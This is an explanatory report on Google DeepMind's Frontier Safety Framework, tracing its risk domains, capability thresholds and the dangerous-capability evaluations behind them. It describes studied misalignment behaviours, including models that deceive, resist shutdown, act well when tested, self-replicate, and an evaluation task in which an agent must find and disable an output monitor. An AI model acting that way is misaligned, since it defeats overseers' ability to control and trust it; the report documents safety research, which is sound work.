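# Why Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the risk domains it does

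## The Framework and its four versions

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is a public document in which Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, sets out how it will detect and handle the most severe harms that its most capable AI models might cause or help someone cause. The company first published it on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. Every version names a few areas of possible harm, such as cyber attacks, and sets the level of ability in each area at which a model would need extra protection. No two versions have the same list of areas.

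The current version, 3.1, of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is deliberately limited to severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. These are models whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Google addresses other risks through its AI Principles and other safety practices, so a rude or biased answer from a chatbot falls outside the Framework.

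Google DeepMind wrote the first version as company policy, and no statute required it. A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, suggests in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the latest version may now also help to show how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. Rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance documents for California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, but Google apparently has not. The same analyst notes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" throughout, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind".

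### Responsible capability scaling and the Seoul summit

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) credited an existing practice, then called "Responsible Capability Scaling". Under this practice, a developer identifies the capability levels at which a model would pose heightened risk without extra safeguards, sets up ways to detect when a model reaches them, plans the safeguards in advance, and involves outsiders where appropriate. Precautions therefore depend on what a model can do, regardless of its size or release date.

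A footnote to that first version pointed to a British government paper on frontier AI safety, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that shared its expertise with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework, by GovAI's count. Others followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Google has since replaced the old name with "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", but the four parts are almost unchanged in version 3.1.

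Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the Framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, where they called it exploratory and described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". They aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. The company had no record of severe harm to draw on, so its first list of areas was a forecast of where danger would come from.

Google DeepMind published the Framework a few days before an AI safety summit in Seoul. On launch day, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would discuss the Framework at the summit, where other industry leaders would also be present. At the summit, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

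In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, one reader hoped that the company had been rushing to publish something before the Seoul summit and would soon share something stronger. The reader said the document would be "quite disappointing" if nothing more came for months. This was an outsider's guess about the company's motive. The document is seven pages long, and Google DeepMind left a good deal to later versions.

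In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul promises by delaying the safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025). The dispute was about how promptly and fully Google reports its tests, not about its choice of risk areas.

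### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and may be able to remove the safeguards its developer built in. The Framework therefore has two kinds of protection. Security mitigations keep people from stealing or tampering with the weights. Deployment mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it.

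A risk domain is an area of possible severe harm for which the Framework sets thresholds. The main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which Google DeepMind defines as a capability level at which, without mitigation, models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a CCL, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to such harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN), for example, a model reaches the CCL when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift (help beyond what they could manage without generative AI) to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because a CCL describes an ability, a model can reach one even if nobody has been harmed.

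Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is "significant but not severe". Of the two TCLs so far, the CBRN one concerns the same people and the same kind of help as the CCL, but smaller attacks. It is unclear how much smaller, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Google never explains what separates significant from severe harm in practice. The other TCL concerns a model's ability to evade basic oversight.

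Early warning evaluations test how close a model is to these thresholds. Testers build them around specific threat scenarios and try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, since a model that performs poorly on its own may do much better inside a well-built system.

Alert thresholds and TCLs both come before a CCL, but they serve different purposes. Google sets an alert threshold slightly short of a CCL to flag models that might, at the current pace of progress, reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A TCL marks a lesser harm that Google considers worth managing whether or not the CCL is near.

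How wide the gap before a CCL must be depends on how often the company tests its models, and its testing schedule has changed. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, quantity of data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. By the company's rough estimate, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Under version 3.1, the company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outside users, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. The newer rule fits the way companies now release frequent updates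 to one underlying model, but it leaves more to the company's judgment than fixed intervals did.

Security levels grade the protection of a model's weights on a five-step scale from the research institute RAND, with each step up meaning defence against a more capable class of attacker. For the CCLs in CBRN, cyber attack and harmful manipulation, version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures may include background checks for staff with sensitive access and mock attacks that simulate a skilled adversary. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for one that could automate the work of any of its teams working on AI capabilities.

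These numbers are recommendations to the whole field, and Google allows itself to settle for less where, for example, other developers protect similar models no better. They also can't be compared directly with the numbers in the first version, which used Google's own scale from 0 to 4. Level 2 on that scale corresponded roughly to RAND's third or fourth level, so the change from "level 2" in 2024 to "level 2+" in 2026 does not indicate a higher recommended level.

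Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google's staff run early warning evaluations to see how close the model is to the TCLs and CCLs in each risk domain. If the model crosses an alert threshold, they analyse how far it is from the CCL and write a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model has reached a TCL or a CCL, the company applies safeguards, checks that the weights are adequately protected (for a CCL, against the recommended security level), and releases the model only if an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

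For a CCL, that body must also have a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to scrutiny, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

### The domains, version by version

The table shows the status of each area of harm in each version. "Candidate" means Google DeepMind named the area as a possible later addition but set no threshold for it. Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

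| Area of harm | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Domain, under the name biosecurity | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | Candidate | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN |
| Cyber attack | Domain | Domain | Domain | Domain |
| Machine learning research | Domain | Domain | Domain | Domain, joined with misalignment |
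| Autonomy | Domain | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Domain | Domain |
| Misalignment | Candidate | Exploratory section on deceptive alignment | Exploratory section | Joined with machine learning research |

CBRN has been on the list since 2025. Of the CBRN risks, the 2024 Framework covered only biosecurity, with one CCL for help to non-experts and one for help to experts. Google DeepMind named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only in a closing section on future work, as "potential candidates for inclusion", and said it already ran evaluations for them. Misaligned AI appeared in the same section. The autonomy domain did have a threshold, but it concerned people who misuse a model able to act for long stretches without supervision, not models that turn against their operators.

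Version 2.0 came out a week before the Paris summit. It widened biosecurity to CBRN and dropped autonomy as a domain. It also contained the first material on deceptive alignment, Google DeepMind's name at the time for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described this as a response to the theoretical problem of models that might one day trick people into giving up control. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a summary in a public database of AI laws and policies, divides the document's subject into misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model, and deceptive alignment.

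In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, the risk that people misuse a highly persuasive model to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new domain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, along with a broader treatment of misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Misalignment kept its "exploratory" label. In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explained that its misalignment CCLs were for illustration only and that it had attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. A model could have reached one of them without triggering the formal decision that a cyber CCL would have required. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which describes how the company applied version 3.0 to that model, also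 covers four domains and includes a separate, exploratory approach to misalignment.

Version 3.1 ended that separate status by merging misalignment into the machine learning research domain. Google gave misalignment a TCL with a process for accepting or refusing the risk, although the CCLs in the merged domain all concern AI research ability. Google now uses "exploratory" for the harmful manipulation CCL, which it says may change substantially as research proceeds. It did not announce this version separately, but added a short note about TCLs to its September 2025 post.

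The first version and the latest both have four domains, but the number of CCLs fell from seven in the first version to five in version 3.1, which also has the two TCLs beneath them. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the September 2025 revision sharpened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest handling, so a shorter list of CCLs need not mean that the company has narrowed its concerns.

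Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. It is at the top of Google DeepMind's own list of versions, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest on 23 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October 2026, includes TCL assessments, a category introduced in version 3.1. The report has separate sections for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but it groups machine learning research and misalignment under the heading "Loss of Control", which is not the Framework's name for that domain. Google has committed to reviewing the Framework at least once a year and may change the domains when it does.

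## The earlier research on dangerous capabilities

A year before Google DeepMind published the Framework, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose AI models for abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the first version of the Framework credits eight of them. The other 11 came from universities, research institutes and two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), three of the company's safety researchers, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, wrote that the paper "set the stage" for their dangerous-capability evaluations.

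### Extreme risks, capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. Their examples were tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also counted serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a marked decline in the quality of public debate, or a widespread loss of power by people and governments. A model that only talks to people could therefore pose an extreme risk even if no one died.

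The first version of the Framework has no comparable figures. Its thresholds mention "severe harm" and "an incident of high severity" without defining the scale of either.

In 2023 there was little direct evidence about harm of this size. The paper cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 36% of whom thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure shows how many researchers were worried, but it doesn't help anyone decide which abilities to worry about. The paper also notes that very few existing tests looked for harm on this scale. Most measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness.

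"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test, one for what a model can do and one for its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. A model might be able to write working attack code and still refuse every request for it. The propensity tests, called alignment evaluations, check for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model.

The authors expected propensity to be much harder to test. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well on purpose.

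Partly for this reason, they suggested as a simple heuristic that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it was misaligned. To release such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

Google DeepMind built the Framework's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in much the same way. Each CCL describes an ability, so the company can define it years before anyone knows how a model with that ability will behave. The first two versions of the Framework also link to a blog post about the paper, Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). The Framework's term "early warning evaluations" echoes the post's title.

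The drawback of the heuristic is that two models with equal abilities but very different tendencies start out in the same category. Version 3.0 partly addresses this. When a model has reached a machine learning research CCL, Google DeepMind can consider evidence about its propensities in judging whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

### Structural risks and incompetence

Shevlane and colleagues left two kinds of risk out of their scope, although they called both important. One was structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. They excluded it because its causes lie mostly outside the model, so testing the model reveals less about it. For instance, if rival armies each hand over more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind, the danger comes largely from the rivalry. Shevlane repeated the point in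 the blog post, warning that some risks "could slip through the net" because they depend too much on outside factors.

The paper also excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, such as a medical system that misreads scans. According to the paper, developers already had suitable tests for these failures, since they can measure a model's accuracy and robustness on the task itself, but they needed new kinds of tests for misuse and misalignment.

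Both reasons are about what testing can do, and neither implies that the excluded harms would be smaller or less likely. A structural failure could easily be extreme by the paper's definition, which includes war between states. The Framework's thresholds are also levels of model capability, so a risk that doesn't show up in a model's capabilities is hard to fit into the Framework.

Google DeepMind kept the same division two years later in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper identifies four areas of risk, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. However, structural risks returned to the Framework in version 3.1 as one way strong AI research ability could lead to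 severe harm.

### From nine capabilities to the Framework's domains

The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities. Most of them are useful for gaining influence or threatening security, and some would help a misaligned model escape human oversight. The list omits abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the web or understanding text. The paper describes the list as non-exhaustive and doesn't rank the nine capabilities or estimate how likely each is to cause harm.

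The table below matches each capability with the nearest part of the Framework. The matches are inferred from the wording of the documents, because the Framework contains no comparison of its domains with the 2023 list.

| Capability in the 2023 paper | What it could include | Nearest match in the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems | Cyber domain, from 1.0 |
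| Weapons acquisition | Helping to build a biological weapon, or gaining access to existing weapons | Biosecurity in 1.0, CBRN from 2.0 |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or making the people who build them much more productive | Machine learning research domain, from 1.0 |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its environment, earning money and renting computers to run other AI systems | Autonomy domain, in 1.0 only |
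| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles | Part of the autonomy domain in 1.0 |
| Situational awareness | Knowing whether it is in training, under test or in use | Deceptive alignment section in 2.0, a Tracked Capability Level in 3.1 |
| Deception | Telling believable lies and keeping them consistent | No domain of its own, but some overlap with misalignment (from 2.0) and harmful manipulation (from 3.0) |
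| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs, or getting them to act unethically | Harmful manipulation domain, from 3.0 |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain and use political influence among many actors | None |

All four of the original domains have a counterpart on the 2023 paper's list, and so does harmful manipulation, the only entirely new misuse domain added since. The resemblance is closest for autonomy. The paper describes a model that earns revenue, spends it on cloud computing and runs many other AI systems. Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold in version 1.0 describes a model that acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company probably did not arrive at this threshold independently.

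Weapons acquisition matches the Framework's domains less closely. Shevlane and colleagues included both gaining access to existing weapons systems and making scientific discoveries that allow new kinds of weapon. Even with the wider CBRN domain, the Framework does not obviously cover a model that helps to design a new conventional weapon.

Long-horizon planning probably lacks its own domain because it makes almost every kind of harm easier. In every version of the framework, Google DeepMind has treated agency and tool use as "cross-cutting" abilities, to be assessed as part of the risk in each domain. This fits with the 2023 paper, which predicted that the riskiest cases would combine several capabilities. The paper added that a model need not have all of them, since users, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the rest.

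The delay over persuasion is harder to explain, because Google DeepMind was already testing for it in 2023, with a game called "Make-me-say" in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that its priority was to develop evaluations for biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication and adaptation. In the same statement the company defined a "risk domain" as an area in which a future model "may be capable of causing significant harm".

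Seven months later, the first Framework included three of these four priorities as domains, with autonomous replication renamed autonomy. Machine learning research replaced persuasion. In that version, Google DeepMind didn't explain the change or mention persuasion as a possible addition. Persuasion became a domain in September 2025, after the company had done further research on manipulation.

The Framework has never had a domain for political strategy. The harmful manipulation domain overlaps with it, but its threshold concerns models that change the beliefs and behaviour of people interacting with them. A model that privately advised a politician on how to outmanoeuvre a parliament wouldn't have to manipulate anyone itself. Google DeepMind hasn't explained the omission in the Framework. Perhaps it left political strategy out because the harm would depend so much on institutions and rivals,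 as structural risks do.

### The March 2024 evaluation suite

By the end of 2023 Google DeepMind was using tests of this kind on its own products. The technical report *Gemini* (2023), on the first Gemini models, cites Shevlane and colleagues for the idea of dangerous capabilities and gives results for cyber attack, persuasion and deception, and self-proliferation. The stronger models solved some entry-level hacking puzzles, but all of them struggled with puzzles that required longer exploration and planning. Agents running on the models weren't close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks.

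In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Shah and colleagues called it the broadest such suite published by then. Dragan and colleagues announced the Framework two months later and named this work as a basis for it. They said the suite particularly emphasized autonomous agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps without help. The first Framework also shows this emphasis, since three of its seven CCLs describe a model doing a whole job by itself: sustaining copies of itself, fully automating certain cyber attacks, and fully automating AI research.

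Phuong went through the tests in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, given after the Framework came out. She described four main categories.

- **Cybersecurity.** An agent tries to solve "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles that people normally do for training or fun.
- **Persuasion.** A model talks to a human participant and tries to win their trust, manipulate them covertly, keep up a lie, or argue them openly into acting against their own interest.
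- **Self-proliferation.** An agent attempts the steps it would need to support itself, such as setting up an email account or a Bitcoin address. A related group of tasks covers machine learning work, including small training runs.
- **Self-reasoning.** An agent has to notice and change something about its own situation. In one task it must write an email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks such words in its output, so it can succeed only by working out that the monitor exists and disabling it.

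Pass-or-fail scores on tasks like these aren't much use as an early warning, because a model that fails completely gets the same score as one that nearly succeeds. Phuong and colleagues therefore looked for ways to measure how close a model was to completing a task it failed.

Their milestone method divides a task into stages. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a later paper on the statistics of such tests, the researchers ran the agent ten times from the start of each stage, with the earlier work already done. They combined the results to estimate the chance that the agent would complete the whole task in one attempt. They reported a cautious upper bound, with a 97.5% probability that the true chance lay below it. For this calculation, they initially assumed that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each stage.

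One task, implementing a research paper, had four stages. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every stage. Ten failures don't rule out success, so under the starting assumption, the average estimate of the success rate is 1 in 12 for each stage. Multiplying the four estimates gives about 1 in 20,700 for the whole task. The reported upper bound was higher, at 1 in 2,700, because it allowed for the chance that the agent was better than its ten runs suggested.

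A bound like this applies to a single attempt, and Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee about a long series of them. If an agent had a 1 in 2,700 chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 2,700 independent attempts. The prepared starting points may also differ from the situations an agent gets itself into. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. An early warning system that relied on such an underestimate would give its warning late.

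Phuong described two other ways to measure partial progress. In the first, a human chooses the best of several options the agent proposes. In the second, researchers record a human doing the task and calculate the probability that the agent would have taken each of the human's steps. Together with the milestones, these methods give an estimate of how many "bits" of help the agent needs. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of eight suggestions supplies three bits. Phuong hoped that this number would fall fairly smoothly as models improved, so that researchers could plot it over time and predict when a model would succeed without help.

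The researchers also asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, when frontier models would reach certain critical levels. Phuong said the forecast timelines were generally short, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some levels. Test scores were also rising quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, scored about 20% higher on most tests and about 10% higher on some persuasion tests. Its scores rose roughly another 30% within a few weeks when her team deliberately tried to get more out of the models, so a low score could mean that the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

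### What the tests can justify

Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's initial research suggested future models were "most likely to pose severe risks" in the framework's first four domains. To support this claim, the company would need to compare the likelihood and size of the harm across a wider set of areas, including ones it rejected. The evaluation suite doesn't make that comparison. A hacking test shows whether a model can hack, and repeated tests show how fast that ability is improving, but neither shows that hacking is more dangerous than political manipulation. The forecasts have the same limit because they predict when an ability will arrive, not how much damage it would do.

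The suite doesn't closely match the domains either. One of its four main categories, persuasion, wasn't a domain in May 2024, and the biosecurity domain had no matching main category. Phuong called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models", yet it was the subject of the autonomy domain. Google DeepMind could reasonably include an unlikely danger if the harm would be great enough, but it published no comparison of likelihood and harm alongside the first Framework.

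Phuong's talk suggests that the company also had a practical criterion. She said her team considered the Framework's seven threat models "particularly likely and particularly tractable to address". The announcement mentioned likelihood but not tractability. It makes sense to consider tractability when a company has limited staff, and a threshold that nobody can test for would do little to help decide whether to release a model. But it means that an area's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is safe.

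An outside review of version 3.0, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reached a similar view and gave Google DeepMind 10% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The reviewers accepted that the company intends to concentrate on high-risk domains, but they found neither a detailed set of scenarios from which it had chosen nor a detailed justification for treating the chosen ones as the most severe or probable.

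In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, but they admitted that nobody could foresee every route to extreme harm and warned that developers might trust the results too much. Phuong acknowledged that the link between the suite's tests and the threat models was "very rough", and that the tests were still too easy to show when a model had reached a level that called for drastic action.

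## How a risk becomes a domain with a threshold

Google DeepMind's rule for deciding what the Framework covers has two parts, one for choosing the risk domains and one for setting a Critical Capability Level (CCL) in each domain. The two parts appear in different places in the document, but the current version has enough detail to put the steps in order.

### The steps in order

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind starts with a broad survey of the risks its models could pose, then asks which could be severe or, since April 2026, at least significant. It drops any harm that has little to do with what a model can do, however large the harm is. It then chooses as its risk domains the areas where the remaining risks "may be most likely to arise from future models".

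To set the threshold, staff look for the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. They define the CCL as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have for those paths to work. Suppose a path has four steps, and the people who might follow it can already manage three of them. The minimal capability is the ability to help them with the fourth. The company then writes specific scenarios for each domain and bases its early warning evaluations on them.

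If a model reaches no threshold, Google treats its severe risk as acceptable, on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to the scenarios. This reasoning is sound only if staff have found all the paths to harm that matter. A model could stay below every CCL and still make severe harm possible through a path that nobody thought of and that needs different or weaker abilities. Google limits itself to "main" and "foreseeable" paths, so it doesn't claim to have ruled this out.

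The survey covers a broad range of risks, but most of those kept after it are either misuse or misalignment. Google DeepMind explained why it concentrated on these two in its April 2025 plan for artificial general intelligence. The company expected ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, and it thought that fixing one model or stopping one user wouldn't prevent structural risks. These reasons are largely about which safeguards a developer can build.

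### What goes into the judgement

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company considers the "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models, along with "other sources of information". An affordance is something a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as run code or send email. Five months later, Google DeepMind put almost the same passage into version 3.1 of the framework and named some of the other sources: internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant outside research. Outsiders could check only the outside research, but the company doesn't identify which research it used at this step.

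In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind first names its domains and says that it "then" carries out threat modelling in each of them, studying who could cause harm, by which steps, and how much. Because this work covers only domains the company has already chosen, the threat models, like the March 2024 tests, can't be used to rank a chosen domain against an area it left out.

The evidence also differs widely between domains. For cyber attack, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage would have cost. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN), they used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. For harmful manipulation, they started from an earlier research paper and focused on the settings that in-house experts thought "least remote". For machine learning research,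 they relied on extensive internal research, and for misalignment, they relied on a paper about the abilities a model would need to sabotage its developers' work. So "most likely" can hardly mean that the company calculated a probability for each area on one scale and took the highest.

New evidence may also tend to confirm the existing list. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from monitoring its released models, including from incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". Other kinds of incidents could still reach the people who maintain the list, because the company also promises to keep looking for new domains as part of its wider research. But it doesn't specify how those incidents would reach them, or what number or type of incidents would add a new domain to the list.

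### How the wording changed

The table gives the key phrases in each version. All four versions also contain the phrase "minimal set of capabilities".

| Version | Why the company chose these domains | Paths it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "initial research indicates" that future models "seem most likely to pose risks" there | "main paths through which a model could cause harm" |
| 2.0 | "based on early research, we believe" that severe harm "may be most likely" there | "main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm" |
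| 3.0 | "based on early research, we have determined" that severe risks "may be most likely" there | "main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm" |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0, but with "significant or severe risks" | As in 3.0 |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added the words "foreseeable" and "severe", which narrowed the search. In version 3.0, it replaced "cause" with "result in", which more easily covers harm where a model is one of several contributors. The company also changed its wording from what "seems" likely to what it "believes" and then to what it has "determined", though it still called the research "early".

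Google DeepMind justified two domains differently from the rest. When it added deceptive alignment in version 2.0, it declined to estimate how likely the problem was and said it wanted to prepare for the possibility. The case for including machine learning research has been mostly indirect. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has argued that strong abilities in this area could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which would make several other kinds of harm more likely.

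### From reasons for danger to reasons for security

The first version of the framework gave a "Rationale" for each CCL, explaining why the capability would be dangerous. Most of these entries describe what people can do now and what would change if a model helped them. Many biological threats, for example, were out of reach for non-experts, who didn't know how harmful the agents could be or how to obtain and misuse them. A model that filled in this knowledge would make society more vulnerable to attack by "malicious amateurs". People with little expertise could already attack poorly defended computer systems, but automation would make these attacks much cheaper and allow many more of them.

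In version 2.0, the column became "Recommended security level and rationale", and Google DeepMind used it mainly to explain how well developers should protect a model's weights. The company weighed the damage a stolen model could do against the abilities of the likely thieves and the harm tighter security could do to innovation. For CBRN, it reasoned that a leak could be highly damaging, but that the poorly resourced people it was worried about were unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights.

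Some of the older reasoning remained after this change, especially for cyber attack and machine learning research, but less remained after the next revision. Version 2.0 had a footnote with examples of "high impact" cyber attacks, such as those with large and predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept "high impact" in its cyber threshold but dropped the examples.

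Harmful manipulation, which was added in version 3.0, has never had the older kind of rationale. Its entry explains only that moderate security is enough because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. If anything, these are reasons to worry less about manipulation than about the other domains. The company gives its reasons for worrying about manipulation at all in its research papers and model reports.

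The change has a fairly innocent explanation. In 2024 Google DeepMind had not yet matched its safeguards to its CCLs and listed this as future work. Once it had assigned a security level to each CCL, it needed to justify the levels, and it probably reused the existing column. Still, the document that sets out the company's risk domains now includes less about why they are dangerous than the first version did.

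### From capability to expected harm

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that it had chosen its CCLs "to be conservative" and that it was "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm". A model might therefore reach a CCL without making the world noticeably more dangerous. The thresholds mostly described what someone could do with the model. One cyber threshold, for instance, was reducing the resources needed for a high-impact attack at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024.

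Version 3.0 has no such note. In it, Google DeepMind defined all three misuse CCLs by "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Flynn and colleagues explained that the Framework is meant to "address risks in proportion to their severity". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind added that it now assesses real-world harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

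Expected harm usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Google DeepMind doesn't give a formula, but the standard calculation would be

additional expected harm = sum over all scenarios of (P₁ × H₁ − P₀ × H₀)

where P₁ is the probability of a scenario when people have the model and H₁ is the harm it would then do, while P₀ and H₀ are the same quantities without generative AI. Imagine an attack that would kill 50,000 people. If a model raises the chance of such an attack from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 500, and the number of deaths stays the same, the additional expected harm is 50,000 × 0.001, or 50 deaths a year.

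Whether this imaginary model reaches the CCL depends on what "at severe scale" refers to. If it refers to the attack, the model probably does, since 50,000 deaths would be severe by almost any standard. If it refers to the expected total, 50 deaths a year might not be enough. The first reading fits better with the rest of version 3.0, where Google DeepMind judges safeguards by whether they have brought "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" down to an acceptable level. But that reading requires a cutoff below which an increase is too small to count, and the company hasn't published one.

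The new definition may already have affected a result. According to Google DeepMind, an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and the company couldn't rule out that it had also reached the CCL until further analysis showed that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro, which the company assessed under version 3.0, didn't reach the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and about as well on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories.

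The company describes the updated Framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". A critic could reply that it raised the thresholds just as its models were approaching them. Both could be true, because a cautious threshold that gives false alarms will look too strict once better evidence comes in. But Gemini 3 Pro still crossed the alert threshold for cyber attack under the revised Framework, as two Gemini 2.5 models had under the older rules.

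Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it answers questions about cloning. To check a claim about expected harm, they would also need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without the model, and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind's own tests still mostly measure capability, and its experts judge the potential harm from the results. For CBRN, the company calls this a "holistic, expert-led decision".

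The thresholds for machine learning research did not change in this way. They still mark points on the way to more powerful AI, based on how much a model speeds up or automates the work of AI researchers, while the CCLs in some other domains represent estimates of harm. Google DeepMind explains that the scenarios in machine learning research are too "abstract, uncertain, and novel" for it to quantify their effects, so it set these CCLs where its research suggested a general need for stronger safeguards.

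### Thresholds for lesser harm

Because the misuse CCLs were defined by severe harm, a model could help people carry out attacks that did real damage and still reach no CCL if the damage did not count as severe. Google's ordinary safety practices would still apply to it, but the Framework would not require a formal decision about the risk.

Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Google added in version 3.1, partly fill this gap. In a note on the change, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new levels would help the company "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". They didn't connect this with the move to expected harm seven months earlier, but the two changes may well be related, because a lower tier makes more sense once the upper tier applies only to severe harm.

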